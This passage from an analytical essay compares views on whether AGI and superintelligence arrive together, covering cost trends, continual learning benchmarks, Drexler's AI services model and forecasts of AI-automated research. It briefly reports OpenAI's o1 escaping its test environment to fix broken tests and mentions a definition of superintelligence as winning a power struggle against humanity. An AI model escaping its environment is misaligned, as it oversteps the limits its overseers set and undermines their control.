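The containment argument is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict when either milestone will arrive or how much AI will change before then.

Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs \$1 billion today would cost about \$250,000 in six years and just under \$1,000 in ten. They imagine a world in which almost anyone could spend a few dollars to produce a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, or to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, as AI did in 2026. They call this "cognitive industrialization", and it could happen even if the best models stopped improving.

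The usual reply, which echoes Bostrom, is that only a general system can replace people rather than help them. Genewein and colleagues partly accept this because they expect any tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks as everything else gets cheap.

The model in *Organizing Intelligence* gives a way to check both claims. It measures a firm's competence by the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, $y_1$ at coding and $y_2$ at writing:

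$$L = \frac{2}{1/y_1 + 1/y_2}$$

The harmonic mean penalises weakness even more than the geometric mean. The coder working alone, with skills of 9 and 1, has a competence of 1.8. An AI ten times as good at coding but no better at writing has a competence of 1.98, and no improvement in its coding could raise that to 2. But a firm with equal numbers of these AIs and human writers has a competence of about 9, compared with 5 for a firm of human coders and writers. An AI with one superhuman skill can therefore greatly increase a firm's competence while depending completely on the people in it.

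The same formula gives the invented system with five abilities a score of about 129, which would make it an AGI but not yet a superintelligence. None of the three earlier rules produced that classification.

Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter definition of superintelligence, based on whether a system could replace people. A system would be an ASI if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. The coding AI would fail this test, because adding writers raises its competence from about 2 to 9. They rejected the definition partly because it could suggest that people had become obsolete, even though someone would still have to use the system to produce things people want.

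Whether AI replaces workers depends on its cost as well as its ability. Imas and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, firms employ machines and no people if AI beats every combination of people at everything and costs no more than the lowest wage people will accept. With the cost of running one copy of the AI set at 1 and that lowest wage at 0.25, the coders and writers still had jobs when AI had just become superintelligent, but the coordinators had lost theirs.

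The result was very different when people wouldn't work for less than 1. Imas and colleagues held the AI's task skill at 4 and gradually raised its coordination. At about 0.85, all twelve coders and writers lost their jobs at once, because firms made up only of AI had become cheaper than firms made up only of people. The numbers are invented, so this shows only what could happen. It also supports only half of the reply, because breadth mattered, since the AI could both code and write, but superintelligence was unnecessary. The AI that replaced the workers was a minimal AGI, worse than the best person at each of coding, writing and coordination.

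## The view that the two milestones will arrive almost together

People who hold the third view expect the first AGI to be close to superintelligent already, unlike the AI in that example, which replaced workers without having any outstanding ability. They reason that AI's abilities improve unevenly, so by the time the weakest one reaches human level, most of the others will be far above it.

### The last gap

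AI Impacts (2014), a group that studies the future of AI, gave an early version of this argument. It took "human-level" to mean at least as good as a person at each mental skill, and concluded that the first human-level machine would probably be superhuman because it would be much better than people at many of those skills. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, gave the example of arithmetic, which any human-level AI built that year would have done far better than people. She thought the term "human-level" was misleading because it suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing, when we would usually call a machine with every human skill "extremely superhuman".

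A glossary by AISafety.info, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, also predicts that AI will be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it is at least human-level at all of them. It adds that superintelligence may follow soon after the other milestones, for example through an intelligence explosion. Bostrom likewise had self-improvement in mind when he compared AI to a train that might not stop, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station". The last-gap argument requires only that some abilities be well ahead of others, not that AI improve itself.

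This view also depends on a demanding definition of AGI. AI Impacts rejected a looser one, which would call a machine human-level if it were competitive with a person overall, even if it lacked some skills and was superhuman at others. Its objection was that a company may already pay more for a microscope than for an employee, yet the microscope isn't human-level in any interesting sense. But if AGI only has to match people at most tasks, as in Google DeepMind's definition, AI can reach it while its worst abilities still lag, and superintelligence could be far off.

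### The capability overhang

A more dramatic version of the view supposes that AI lacks just one insight. Current models already have more knowledge than any person and work much faster. If someone found the missing insight and applied it to such a model, the resulting system would have these strengths from the start. Strengths that exist before the insight is found are called a capability overhang. Even if the new ability were crude at first, the system might still be the most capable one in existence.

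Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, guessed in a 2023 TED talk that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs away, each as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The overhang depends on whether the number is zero. If it is, models should progress from an intern's tasks to a senior researcher's, perhaps very quickly, and people will see it happen. If it is one or two, AI could go from a useful but limited tool to a superintelligence with little warning.

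### How long the gap would last

The five-ability system from the previous section makes it possible to check the argument. It scored 1000 for knowledge, 1000 for speed, 300 for mathematics, 120 for persuasion and 40 for long projects. Judge it by its lowest ability, with AGI at 100 and superintelligence at 200, and suppose that every ability doubles each year. The time until AGI is

$$\log_2\frac{100}{40} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}$$

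On that day the system scores 2500 for knowledge and speed, 750 for mathematics and 300 for persuasion, so it is extremely superhuman in Grace's sense. But its score for long projects takes another year to rise from 100 to 200, and the system isn't superintelligent until then. Neither date would change even if the system had started with a score of a million for knowledge.

The result is the same if the overall score is the geometric or harmonic mean of the five abilities instead of the lowest one. Doubling all five doubles both means, so the score still takes a year to go from 100 to 200. A year is short compared with the decades that some forecasters expect, but that is because growth is fast, and the unevenness of the abilities doesn't affect it.

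The gap can easily be longer. Suppose persuasion doubles only every five years while everything else still doubles yearly. AGI arrives on the same date, because persuasion is already above 100, but persuasion then takes

$$5\log_2\frac{200}{120} \approx 3.7 \text{ years}$$

to reach 200. The ability that delays superintelligence is not the one that delayed AGI.

In the overhang case, by contrast, the score for long projects might stay at 40 for a year, then jump to 250 when someone finds the missing insight.

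| Long projects | Persuasion | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double yearly | Doubles yearly | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Double yearly | Doubles every five years | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Jump to 250 after a year | Doubles yearly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Jump to 250 after a year | Doubles every five years | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The two milestones coincide only in the third case. The last ability has to jump past both thresholds at once, and every other ability must already be above the higher one. If even one ability improves slowly, the milestones arrive at different times.

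The other way to bring the milestones together is to define superintelligence so that it allows one weak ability. If a superintelligence only has to score 200 on four of the five abilities, the gap in the last case disappears. In the first case, superintelligence arrives about seven months before AGI, because persuasion reaches 200 well before long projects reach 100.

*Four Phases of AGI* contains a definition of this kind, which counts AI as superintelligent once it would win a power struggle against humanity. An AI could presumably do that without matching humans at everything, such as judging poetry. But this definition also sets a much higher bar, since it compares AI with everyone at once. The essay argues that the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence may be wide because large companies and governments employ hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of people, and outdoing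 all of them is much harder than outdoing one person. One possible timeline in the essay has human-level AI from 2025 and superintelligence from 2035. Headcount alone is a weak reason to expect a delay, though, because a company that has one AGI can run many copies of it. The copies would still have to work well together, which teams of AI agents did badly in the 2025 research that Imas and colleagues cited.

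Raising the threshold for superintelligence lengthens the gap even if the measure stays the same. If the threshold were ten times human level instead of twice, the gap in the table's first case would be 3.3 years.

### Continual learning as the missing piece

The usual candidate for the missing insight is continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience without losing earlier knowledge. According to the conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), researchers often describe it as a major missing component of modern AI.

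A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the newsletter Transformer, explains that companies freeze the weights when they release a model, and that teaching it something new afterwards tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking up stored notes, not updating its weights.

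Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that notes are a poor substitute for learning. He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each beginner away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. No beginner would ever play well this way, however good the instructions became. Patel's human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his audience and his tastes. The models he tried on similar work started out fairly well but didn't improve.

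Patel also argued that closing this gap could have a sudden effect, because copies of a model could pool what they learn. A single AI would in effect be learning every job at once, while a person learns one at a time. He wrote that such an AI "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even if its algorithms improved no further.

One reader replied with a rough estimate that a human brain does $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime and that AI training runs would soon use $10^{27}$. If a model could learn as much from each operation as a person does, one training run would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. This is the best argument for the overhang, because it treats learning as the one ability in the profile that improves the others. The same reader warned that the takeoff might be slower if learning from few examples turned out to need a lot of computation.

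Patel himself doesn't expect a sudden change. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared continual learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, but nobody "solved" it that year, and it was still improving five years later. He expected an early version of continual learning in 2026, expected competitors to copy it soon after, and thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years. He agreed that a sudden, complete solution would be decisive.

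Researchers disagree about how close a solution is. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying one in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that Nested Learning, a Google design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated the problem as unsolved. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that anyone needs to solve it, because he expects larger systems to end up with something indistinguishable from human learning. If he is right, the gap will close gradually, without a separate breakthrough.

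Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how much AI agents learn from experience. For *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) ran each system on the same series of problems with and without its memory of the earlier ones. In one series, the agent answered 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, which the researchers reorganised halfway through. A system that remembered the labels needed fewer searches, but it also had to notice when its knowledge went out of date. Across six fields, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in view, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. The same model with a notepad achieved 18.2%, and a common failure was sticking to an early mistake despite feedback.

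The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) used 120 series of five work assignments, each drawing on the ones before. In one series, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect a chip design and later has to reuse that list in a security review. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. Feedback and a second try added only 5.3 percentage points for the median system. These results measure learning less directly than the comparison by Asawa and colleagues, because an agent that failed one assignment for any reason forfeited the rest of the series.

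Models can therefore already learn something on the job, which counts against the idea that the ability is missing entirely. But neither benchmark tested a system that changes its own weights, so the results don't rule out a jump from a method that does. *A Definition of AGI* also reports no progress in long-term memory storage, which gives some support to the idea that a part is missing.

### Gaps that look gradual

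Other weaknesses look more like matters of degree than a missing part. Office agents that get a workday right once but not three times in a row are unreliable, and reliability can improve a little with every model. Taste, which Mollick found lacking in Fable, may improve the same way. Even continual learning could arrive gradually. Another reader of Patel's essay expected companies to retrain their models on recent work every week, then every day, and later replace this clumsy method with something better.

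Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, predicts that AI will be only modestly better than people for years, if not decades. A big project has layers of planning, and the weaknesses in each layer multiply. If a worker's plan has twice as many steps as it needs and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. A small gain in ability can therefore turn an impossible task into an easy one. But tasks will reach that point at different times, and complex and novel projects will probably be last.

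The post also observes that computers beat people at multiplication by an astronomical margin and at chess by a much smaller one. If the margin keeps shrinking as tasks become more open-ended, the abilities that reach human level last will also stay closest to it, and a long time will pass between the two milestones. This is only a guess from a few examples. The post also claimed that AI could not handle software of any real size, but by 2026 AI was translating programs of 500,000 lines.

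### Price and speed

"Human-level" may also refer to cost. Grace distinguished a machine that can do what a person does at any price from one that can do it for a person's wage, and thought the first could plausibly come years earlier. An AI that could do everything a person can, but cost \$10 billion a year to run or took a month to answer an email, would hardly be close to superintelligence. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, the \$10 billion AI would take about eight years to become as cheap as an employee paid \$100,000 a year.

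AI Impacts replied that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much as a person to run, which suggests a short delay. At the same rate, a tenfold difference would disappear in about 20 months. AI Impacts didn't put much weight on this reply, because an early human-level system might also be much slower than a person.

The reply is stronger because today's models are already fast and fairly cheap, and a model that gained one missing ability might remain fast and cheap. But continual learning could be expensive. Companies keep costs down by running thousands of conversations through the same weights at once. Patel estimated in August 2026 that the only user of a personal set of weights might need over a hundred times as much computing for the same work. A large organisation with enough simultaneous users could avoid most of that extra cost, so it might have an affordable AI that learns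 on the job years before an individual does.

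## The view that specialised superhuman systems make a general one unnecessary

People who hold this view doubt that anyone needs a single AI that can learn every job. They would be content with one system that designs drugs better than any chemist and another that finds software flaws better than any security team. If such systems covered enough fields, AGI might come later or not at all.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

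The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler developed this view in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He starts from the fact that AI companies sell services, such as translation and image recognition. A service is a task done for a person or another program. Drexler expects the range of services to grow until superintelligent services cover practically everything people want done.

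Some of these services develop new ones. If a hospital wanted software to plan radiotherapy, development services would clarify the request, propose designs, build and test the system, and upgrade it once doctors had used it.

Drexler agrees that all this would amount to general intelligence. He calls his model "comprehensive AI services", and writes that "comprehensive" means effectively the same as "general" in AGI. But he sees no need for an "AGI agent", a single self-modifying system that contains all these abilities and pursues goals in the world.

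He pictures the services as tiles covering a space of tasks, with similar tasks close together. To find the right tile, software can describe a task and a service as two long lists of numbers, $q$ and $k$, and calculate how similar they are:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and usually close to 0 if they are unrelated. The online retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of matching to choose recommendations from billions of products. If no tile covers a task, it goes to a slower and more expensive service, which builds a new tile.

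### Learning and competence

Drexler thinks the standard definitions of superintelligence confuse the ability to learn with the competence that learning produces. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and experts intelligent because of what they can already do. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems very well. An AI company can separate the two completely by training a system, freezing it and selling the frozen version, which keeps its competence but can no longer learn.

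In Drexler's model, frozen weights are good engineering, though Patel regards them as a serious defect. A central service pools the experience of every copy, trains a better version and tests it before release. $N$ copies collect a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time one copy would need. Suppose a hazard occurs once per million hours of driving and each car drives for an hour a day. On average, a single car would meet the hazard once in about 2,700 years, and a fleet of 100,000 cars would meet it every ten days.

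Pooling helps less when only one client has the relevant knowledge. Patel's editors, for example, couldn't have learned his tastes from any number of other people's podcasts.

### Why services might come first

Drexler expects superintelligent-level services before AGI agents partly because AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training methods, benchmarks and chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything, so developers can automate them one at a time.

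He also points out that an AGI agent able to improve itself would have to be good at building AI. Its less capable predecessors would have some of this skill, and developers would use them to build products long before anyone had a complete agent. Combining every ability in one autonomous system would make it harder to build, and he doesn't see what clients would gain.

If Drexler is right, the order of the milestones depends on whether we count the services separately or together. Individual services would become superhuman in many fields before any single system is an AGI, but the services as a group would reach AGI first and superintelligence later, as most forecasters expect. Drexler includes a service that gives clients a single interface to all the others, so the group could hold a conversation, unlike the scientific community, which Bostrom excluded from his definition of superintelligence.

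### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

A newer version of the view starts from the claim that human intelligence isn't general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival and that people don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

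Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected to this argument, saying that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. They are right, but this is mainly an objection to the word "general". Under the usual definitions of AGI, AI only has to match people at human tasks, which is easier if people's abilities are narrow.

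They propose an alternative goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is an AI that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, so a system that learned a new board game in a day would rank above one that needed a month, even if the slower one already knew more games.

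Their case for specialisation draws on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem. They add that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. They would therefore use separate AIs for folding proteins, as AlphaFold does, and for folding laundry.

The theorem is weaker support than it sounds. It covers all possible problems, including patternless ones that nobody wants solved, so one method could still be best at everything people care about. The energy argument assumes that training for one task does nothing for the others. Suppose instead that a fraction $s$ of training helps with every task, and the system divides the rest equally among $n$ tasks. A budget of $B$ then gives each task the equivalent of

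$$sB + \frac{(1-s)B}{n}$$

If $s$ is 0.8 and there are 100 tasks, each task gets about 80% of what a specialist with the same budget would get, so the specialist has the advantage. But a company that can sell one system for all 100 tasks might afford 100 times the budget, and each task would then get about 80 times as much as the specialist. These numbers are invented. Goldfeder and colleagues also note that tasks can interfere with one another in training, though they accept that training on related tasks together can help.

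Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal differs from Drexler's mainly in the role it gives learning. Drexler assigns learning to development services, so a finished product doesn't need to learn, while Goldfeder and colleagues make fast learning the goal. They also reject the word "general", which Drexler keeps. Yet their goal is at least as ambitious as AGI, because anyone who had such an AI could train one copy for each job, and together the copies would outdo people at everything.

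### Whether agents beat tools

A common reply to proposals for limited AI is that people will prefer systems that act. A tool AI gives people information and lets them act on it, as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will replace such tools because they are more useful and more intelligent.

Agents are more useful partly because they don't wait for people. If human approval takes up a fraction $h$ of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast. For example, if a trading program spends half its time waiting for a supervisor's approval, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

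Agents can also choose what to learn from. If a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, finding its melting point to within a degree takes on the order of 1,000 measurements at random temperatures. It takes about ten if each measurement is halfway between the highest temperature that failed to melt it and the lowest that melted it. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose just to answer questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

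These are good arguments against AI that only gives advice. They are much weaker against Drexler's model, because his services include agents. He counts a self-driving car as a service, even though it acts constantly, because its task has limits. Development services can also choose their own data and experiments. He expects people to let AI act alone when speed is critical but to keep strategic decisions for themselves, since an AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options.

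Gwern's commercial argument is harder to answer. Investors want money rather than good advice about shares, and making money has no natural limit. Drexler himself writes that people may well build agents that simply maximise money, and that these would be particularly difficult to deal with.

Limiting an agent's task may not limit its behaviour, either. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, whatever its engineers intended. It cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but in this case a bounded task did not prevent it.

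### Whether combining specialists takes a generalist

Even with excellent specialists, someone has to work out what the client wants, divide up the work and notice when the parts don't fit together. Drexler answers that coordination is one more service, and that companies already work this way. For example, managing a chemical plant takes only a little of what its chemists, engineers and accountants know.

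A plant manager doesn't need to be the best chemist, but does have to understand people, plan months ahead and deal with problems nobody foresaw. An AI that could coordinate any project this way would be close to an AGI itself. Superhuman specialists could still arrive before it, but a comprehensive set of services couldn't be fully automated until such an AI existed.

Drexler later added a generalist role to his account. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025), he described models that direct specialised agents, and wrote that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

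Some work may also be impossible to divide. If inventing a new field of science doesn't break down into narrow tasks, one of the services has to be generally intelligent. Drexler's best evidence that work divides more easily than it seems is a 2017 translation system with thousands of small networks, a few of which were selected by a managing component for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of the text without being assigned them. But the developers trained the networks together as one system, so the result doesn't show that separately built specialists would work as well together.

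### The success of general training

This view is hardest to reconcile with how companies built the best AI after 2019. Drexler had written that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and that it was hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. Companies then succeeded with foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and adapt to many uses.

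The 2023 post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticised Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models and giving the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. One reader of the post thought the trend was towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, rather than millions of separate AIs.

Drexler accepted part of this criticism in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and language models had shown that one general technology could provide many of them. He thought this significantly weakened his claim that a single general system would be more complicated to build, and he thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed. But he also saw general ability as an advantage for his model of specialised services, because it makes specialising easier.

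His report had already distinguished having broad knowledge from performing a broad range of tasks. It suggested that a translation service would benefit from knowing about history, chemistry and engineering, even if it only translated. He missed that the same training would also produce a system able to write software.

Goldfeder and colleagues say their view is compatible with the success of general methods. They agree that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on experts' knowledge of a field. Future designers of protein-folding systems may therefore need to know less about proteins, but Goldfeder and colleagues think the systems themselves will still gain from specialising in proteins.

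They also doubt that today's language models can manage long tasks, because errors accumulate. If each step has a probability $e$ of going wrong and the model never corrects a mistake, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model would complete 10,000 steps correctly about once in 22,000 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with Mollick's reports of Claude Fable 5 working for up to a dozen hours. Either such models make far fewer errors, or they correct many of them, which the formula doesn't allow for.

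### General models in specialised jobs

By 2026, people were running copies of general models as agents with separate jobs, such as writing software, testing it and coordinating the other agents. In *Import AI 441* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credited Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT's release, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. Drexler still describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

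Drexler was right about much of how AI work would be organised. Companies sell fixed versions of their models, and clients give these models limited tasks and divide work among them. But the systems doing the work are often copies of the same general model. A copy assigned to test software could also write a legal brief, because only its instructions make it a specialist, and its user can change those in a sentence. This weakens one of the safety benefits Drexler hoped for, since he wanted developers to limit what a system could do partly by limiting what it learned.

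Separately trained specialists may still prove better or cheaper for many jobs. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) proposes using "judge" models to rate specialists and "router" models to send each question to the most suitable one, and argues that this would outperform a single expensive generalist. It acknowledges that people were still relying mostly on large general models.

Superhuman specialists could still arrive before AGI, despite the success of general training. A general-purpose model can attempt almost any task without reaching human level at most of them, and the models that do specialised work well still have serious gaps. The fourth view therefore holds in a weaker form. Superhuman work in a field doesn't require AGI, but outside a few areas such as protein folding, the easiest way to achieve such work may be to train a very broad model first.

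Not needing AGI wouldn't stop people from building it. Drexler thought in 2019 that someone would probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to and superintelligent-level services would make it easier.

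## The view that a superhuman AI researcher comes first and supplies the rest

People who hold the fifth view think the most important services Drexler described are the ones that develop AI, because those can improve the others. Unlike a superhuman chess program, which produces only better chess, a superhuman AI researcher could work on whatever AI still does badly, such as learning on the job or managing a long project. On this view, AI becomes superhuman at research before it reaches human level in general, then uses that skill to close the remaining gaps.

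Good's 1965 argument already had this form, since it relied only on a machine's skill at designing machines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has added predicted dates to the argument.

### From coder to superintelligence

The group is best known for a scenario in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how superhuman AI might arrive. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Four milestones carry the group's more recent forecasts:

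1. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it.
2. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) applies a similar test to research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly where a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
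3. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.
4. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

None of these milestones is AGI in the usual sense of matching ordinary people at most cognitive tasks. TED-AI easily meets that standard, so AGI can't come later than the third milestone. Under these definitions, though, AGI could come before or after the second.

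The group has changed its dates several times. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. By August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought the SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

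### METR's estimate

The biggest reason for the November change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models.

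The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

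METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current 90% speed-up, or a speed-up of about 70%. This fits the conclusion of Lifland and colleagues that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that rate by November.

The 80% figure matters most for the fifth view and is the hardest to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also thought other factors had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

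Lifland and colleagues then estimated the SAR's arrival in several ways.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in help from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
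| Extending researchers' own reports of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the five methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The earliest date comes from the only method in the table that models how automation speeds up further automation. When Lifland and colleagues also required that model to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, its forecast moved later.

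### How faster research becomes better models

An AI researcher proposes a change to how a model learns, writes the code, tests the change on a small model and examines the result. If it works, the company uses it in a large training run, and the new model helps with the next round of research.

Some of these steps are verifiable tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests or finding a training method that raises a score. Companies can therefore train AI on such work and catch many of its mistakes. It takes much longer to learn whether a gain in a small model will carry over to a large one, or whether a research question was worth asking.

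Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to become to double the overall rate of progress. In her model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a share $s$ of normal progress comes from better algorithms, and training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, doubling progress requires algorithms to improve

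$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

times as fast. This is 3 if $s$ is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds, which matches her estimate of about 2.5 to 3. She widened it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour, $L$, and compute for experiments, $C$. If the two matter equally, then

$$\text{rate of improvement} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

If experiment compute stays on its usual trend, labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra raised this to perhaps 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, which is far more useful than having ten times the staff.

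The economist's habit of asking what people would give up makes these numbers look less likely. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, used a similar model, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best models. He doubted that its researchers would agree. In general, someone who would give up a fraction $f$ of that compute to keep the AI is implying a labour speed-up of

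$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{0.45/0.55}$$

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 30% of the team's compute, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But the question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, so the answer excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The answer also comes from a different company. Tadepalli expected the true speed-up to be somewhat higher.

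### Compute and judgment

METR was confident that training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli pointed out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that METR had not ruled out experiment compute. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. In his model, twice the usual experiment compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.24 with no help from AI. He calculated that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

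If every gain in research speed needs a matching increase in chips, research can speed up only as fast as companies can obtain more chips. This would be true even if AI was the reason for buying them, though it might then be fair to say that AI caused the acceleration.

Limited compute also makes judgment more valuable. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute to run 1,000 experiments a month, and 2% of them lead to something useful. Once the chips are fully occupied, an AI that writes perfect code instantly still gets only 20 useful results, while one that chooses experiments well enough for 6% to succeed gets 60. Forecasters call the skill of choosing experiments well research taste, and in the AI Futures Project's model, AI automates it after coding. Research taste is harder to train than coding because a laboratory can see within days whether an experiment worked, but may never learn what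 a better choice would have produced.

### How general the researcher has to be

By the AI Futures Project's definition, the SAR is a specialist. It could qualify even if it were hopeless at comforting patients, negotiating leases or teaching poetry.

But AI research is much broader than chess. It involves reading, programming, statistics, planning over months, dividing work among colleagues and noticing when a result is too good to be true. The test also removes every human researcher, so nobody remains to do the parts that the AI does badly. *Organizing Intelligence* describes an AI that was brilliant at coding and poor at writing, but it had human writers to help it. The SAR would have no such help. Its speed and numbers might make up for mediocre ideas, but not for being unable to pursue a project past the first week.

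This is a problem for the fifth view. Long-horizon agency, learning from experience and good judgment are the main things AI still seems to lack for AGI. If a SAR needs all three, AI must have them before a SAR can exist, so the SAR can't be what supplies them. By the time it arrives, AI may already be general by the usual standard, and the SAR would explain only the later step to superintelligence.

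One way around this problem is that the research versions of these abilities may be easier for an AI to learn than the general ones. An AI could conceivably manage a three-month series of experiments, where software records every step and results arrive daily, but not a three-month house renovation. Companies can also have an AI practise running experiments in a data centre as often as they can afford.

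The other way is to drop the requirement that the AI work alone. Anthropic's speed-up, whatever its size, came from AI and human researchers working together. People could keep choosing the directions while AI did most of the rest, and together they could close AI's gaps one by one before any AI could replace the people. This version fits the evidence better, but it no longer requires a superhuman researcher to come first. It also implies slower progress, since people would still limit the pace.

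### What AI researchers do alone

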